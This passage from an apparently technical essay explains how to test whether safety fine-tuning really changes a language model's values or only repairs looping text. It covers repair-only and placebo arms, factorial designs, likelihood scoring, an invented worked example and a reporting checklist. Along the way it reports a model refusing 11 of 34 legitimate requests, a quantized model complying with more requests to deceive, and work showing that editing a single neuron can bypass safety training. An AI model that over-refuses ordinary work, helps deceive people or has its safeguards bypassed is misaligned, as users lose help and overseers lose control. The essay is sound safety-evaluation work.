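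A repair-only arm, which is the original model with the repair but no safety method, provides that measurement. The researcher compares it with the original on harmful requests that both answer coherently. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to call the repair neutral, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Kaya used a stricter rule, which counts two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 percentage points of zero. If a tenth of the labels change at random, a test needs about 110 prompts to meet this rule even when the observed shift is exactly zero, and a few hundred would be safer.

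The repair-only arm also shows how much of a safety method's reported gain could come from better text alone. If the repair lowers the reported compliance rate as much as the safety method does, the lower rate is not evidence of a value change. This comparison is less reliable if the repair and the method fix loops on different prompts. It can also fail if the researcher collects loops from harmful requests, because the chosen tokens might then begin refusals or continue harmful instructions. Collecting loops from harmless prompts avoids this second problem.

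### Placebo arms

Besides the safety content itself, fine-tuning on safety data trains the model on more examples in a particular format and length, and some of those examples may teach it to end its answers properly. A placebo arm trains a second copy of the model on the same amount of data in the same form but without the safety content.

The most careful demonstration is İşcan's (2026) *Form, Not Content?*, a preregistered study of small code models. The study tested whether a model that has failed a programming task does better when it learns from information about its errors. Each arm had four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks. İşcan put the information in the prompt in one experiment and trained it into the weights with 1,964 examples in the other. The placebo for the weight training used the same error descriptions, shuffled so that they were paired with the wrong tasks.

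| Arm | Tasks solved, information in the prompt | Tasks solved, information in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real error information | 10 | 8 |
| Placebo with the content removed | 12 | not used |
| Errors from other tasks | 8 | 10 |
| Baseline | 7 | 8 |

Here "solved" means passing the public tests. İşcan decided in advance to conclude that the error information helped only if it beat both the baseline and the placebos by set margins. In the prompt experiment, three more tasks were solved with the error information than in the baseline, which met the margin for that comparison, but two fewer than with the content-free placebo. Without the placebos, a researcher might have reported the 10 to 7 result over the baseline as evidence that the information helped.

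The study was too small to show that real information and placebos are equally good, and İşcan explicitly does not claim that they are. In each paired comparison, the two arms differed on only a handful of tasks. In the pilot, the first version of the content-free placebo removed the programming task along with the error information, so almost anything would have beaten it. This mistake is easy to repeat, but İşcan corrected it before the main test.

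Shuffling would be a poor choice for most safety data, because assigning refusals to requests at random would teach the model to refuse harmless questions. A placebo made of harmless requests with helpful answers seems better, matched to the safety data in number, length, format and system prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a similar control. It teaches a model a special marker meant to contain the effects of later training on risky advice. The control model is given the same system prompts during the later training but is never taught about the marker. If it had done as well, the system prompts alone could have explained the benefit.

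Training on harmless data may still change how often a model complies with harmful requests, as the Alpaca results show. Suppose the original model complies with 40% of harmful requests, the safety-trained model with 30% and the placebo model with 55%. The safety content lowers compliance by 25 percentage points relative to the placebo, but replacing the original model with the safety-trained one lowers it by only 10. Both comparisons are valid, so a paper should specify which one it reports. Each arm also needs several training seeds, because two models trained on the same placebo data could differ by more than the effect under study.

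Edits to individual weights also need placebo controls. Lazaridis and colleagues compared their three-neuron edit of Gemma 4 E4B with five edits that each changed three random neurons in the same layer. With reasoning switched off, the chosen edit left no loops in 48 answers, while the random edits left 7 to 10. Kaya's 8-bit builds and matched perturbations served a similar purpose for quantization. A three-neuron edit could still affect refusal. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), whose work gave Lazaridis and colleagues the idea, found that changing a single neuron can be enough to bypass a model's safety training.

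### Factorial designs

Researchers can also cross the safety method with other factors, testing every combination. Two methods, two decoding settings and two builds require eight arms. If the method's effect is similar across decoding settings and builds, loops are unlikely to explain it, because their frequency should vary a great deal across these conditions. Prasad and Pal's study of quantization and temperature, described earlier, used this design but compared existing models rather than safety methods.

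An effect that appears only in the 4-bit greedy arm is harder to interpret. It may come from broken text, but quantization can also shift refusal directly, so the method may work differently on that build. The researcher has to look at the paired coherent answers to distinguish these explanations.

The most informative factor to cross with the method is the repair itself. Call the score c₀₀ with neither, c₁₀ with the method alone, c₀₁ with the repair alone and c₁₁ with both. The interaction is

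(c₁₁ − c₀₁) − (c₁₀ − c₀₀),

the method's effect with the repair minus its effect without it. If fluency has nothing to do with the result, the interaction should be near zero. But it is expensive to measure. With independent answers and equally large arms, its standard error is twice that of the method's average effect, so the same precision takes four times as many prompts.

To reduce the work, evaluators can repair both arms and compare only the repaired versions. This removes most of the broken text and cancels any shift in refusal that the repair causes equally in both arms, but it can't show how much of the original result came from fluency.

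The order of training also matters, because a safety method applied after the repair may bring the loops back. Repairing each arm at the end avoids this, but Antidoom then trains on each model's own loops, so an arm with few loops gets less training. Reporting the degeneration rate after the last step will show whether the repair lasted.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher tests a 4-bit model on 200 harmful requests, with and without a safety method and with and without a repair. The last three columns give the compliance rate under three ways of treating loops.

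| Arm | Degenerate | Refused | Complied | Loops count as compliance | Loops count as harmless | Loops left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 102 | 38 | 49% | 19% | 27% |
| Method | 10 | 128 | 62 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Repair | 4 | 118 | 78 | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Method and repair | 4 | 130 | 66 | 35% | 33% | 34% |

Without the repair, the result depends on how the researcher scores loops. The method looks 13 points safer if loops count as compliance, 12 points less safe if they count as harmless, and 5 to 6 points less safe if they are dropped. With the repair, it looks about 6 points safer under all three scorings. The interaction, meaning the effect without the repair minus the effect with it, is +7 points under the first scoring and −18 under the second, so fluency affected the original comparison.

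The next step is to check the repair, starting with the 140 prompts that both the original and repaired models answered coherently. Suppose five of these changed from refusal to compliance and five from compliance to refusal. The net shift is zero, with a 90% interval of roughly ±3.7 points, which satisfies Kaya's rule. Of the 60 prompts that had looped, the repaired model complies with 40, refuses 16 and still loops on 4. The loops had mostly replaced compliance, so excluding them made the original look safer than it was.

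Finally, the researcher compares the two repaired arms prompt by prompt, using the 194 prompts that both answered coherently. With the method, 20 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 8 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The method's largest effect was on fluency, cutting degenerate answers from 60 to 10. It probably also caused a small value change, making this copy of the model refuse 12 more of the 194 requests.

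That shift could still be due to the training seed, because the researcher trained only one copy per arm. The experiment also had no placebo arm. If a repaired placebo also carried out about 66 requests, the extra refusals would come from the training itself, not its safety content.

### Harmless requests as a check on damage

A method that makes a model refuse harmful requests should leave its answers to ordinary ones mostly intact. If its answers to both kinds of request get worse, the method may simply have damaged the model. The same check is needed for a result from Agnihotri and colleagues, in which a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B went along with 53.7% of requests to deceive, compared with 42.7% for the original. The 4-bit build wrote far more coherently than the 1.7-billion-parameter model and followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% versus 83.3%), which suggests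 a value change. But its success rate on ordinary requests from real users fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, so some general damage is likely too.

Testing with harmless requests also shows whether a model refuses too much. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on refusals mixed with general data, and varied only the share of general data. With 10% general data, the model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also 11 of 34 legitimate ones. With 50%, it refused 14 of the 16 and only 2 of the 34. The first mixture would have looked better if the team had tested only harmful requests. These samples are small, and the team trained each mixture only once.

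This check can miss damage if the harmless requests are too easy. A model that loops on long instructions may still handle short factual questions well. The harmless set should therefore include tasks that require answers about as long and detailed as those the harmful requests call for.

### Scoring fixed answers by likelihood

Loops can't occur if the model doesn't write anything. Instead of generating an answer, the researcher can supply a refusal and a compliant answer and compute how probable the model finds each. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the log-likelihood is

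S(a) = Σₜ ln P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The difference S(refusal) − S(compliance) measures how strongly the model favours refusing, and the researcher compares this margin between arms.

The main problem is answer length, because each token adds a negative log-probability to the score, so longer answers tend to score lower. A 10-token refusal with a probability of 50% per token scores −6.9, while a 20-token compliant answer with 60% per token scores −10.2. The refusal scores higher even though the model gives each of its tokens a lower probability. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify how many bits their own weights use, avoids this problem by giving all candidate answers the same format and number of tokens. It also scores whole answers because first-token probabilities often don't match what a model goes on to write.

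Even whole-answer scores may not predict behaviour. In an earlier attempt to make their model safer, Menezes and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs of refusals and compliant answers. After training, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average reward margin of 1.03, but when it wrote its own answers, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The team's explanation is that training compared two fixed texts, whereas a free answer depends on which token the model picks first.

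The reward margin also measures change from the starting model, not whether the trained model favours refusal. In DPO, the margin is the change in S(refusal) − S(compliance) multiplied by a constant, here 0.1, so the difference had moved by about 10 towards refusal. If the difference had started at −30, it would now be −20, and the model would still favour compliance.

Likelihood scores and written answers can also rank models differently. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% when it wrote its answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by likelihood and 85.9% in writing. Likelihood scoring is therefore most useful as a second measure, applied in the same way to every arm. If the likelihood margin and the coherent written answers both move towards refusal, a value change is much more plausible than if only one does.

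### Whether a broken model has values to measure

The answers that replace the loops after a repair are evidence about the repaired model, not the broken one. This partly supports the objection that a model unable to write coherently has no values for a repair to preserve.

But a model can lose the ability to write while keeping many of its preferences between given answers. Agnihotri and colleagues had the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B that looped on 42% of unsafe requests rank fixed answers by likelihood. It scored 47.8% on BBQ, a test of social bias, only slightly below the original model's 50.4%. On a set of ethical judgements, it scored 60.1%, compared with 64.4% for the original. These tests are not ideal evidence, because the original did not score very well, and random guessing would get about a third of the BBQ questions right, which limits how far that score could fall. The tests also measure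 judgement, not willingness to help with something harmful.

The objection matters less for a model that is only sometimes incoherent. If changing the temperature or using a higher-bit build makes its answers coherent, and it then refuses the same requests across several such settings, a researcher can reasonably call that a stable disposition. If no setting or repair produces readable answers, the researcher should report that the build is unusable and draw no conclusion about its values.

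### What a paper should report

- The exact build, the program that ran it, the chat template, the decoding settings and the length limit, for every arm.
- The degeneration rate in each arm, on harmful and harmless requests, with the detector's rule and the share of answers that hit the length limit.
- Separate counts of refusals, compliant answers and degenerate answers, so that readers can recompute the score.
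- Paired results for the prompts that both arms answered coherently, the number of such prompts, and bounds for the rest.
- Results for a repair-only arm and a placebo arm, or a statement that the study had none.
- The number of training seeds and the spread between them.
- The refusal rate and the quality of answers on harmless requests.
- Which tests and margins the researchers fixed before they saw the data.
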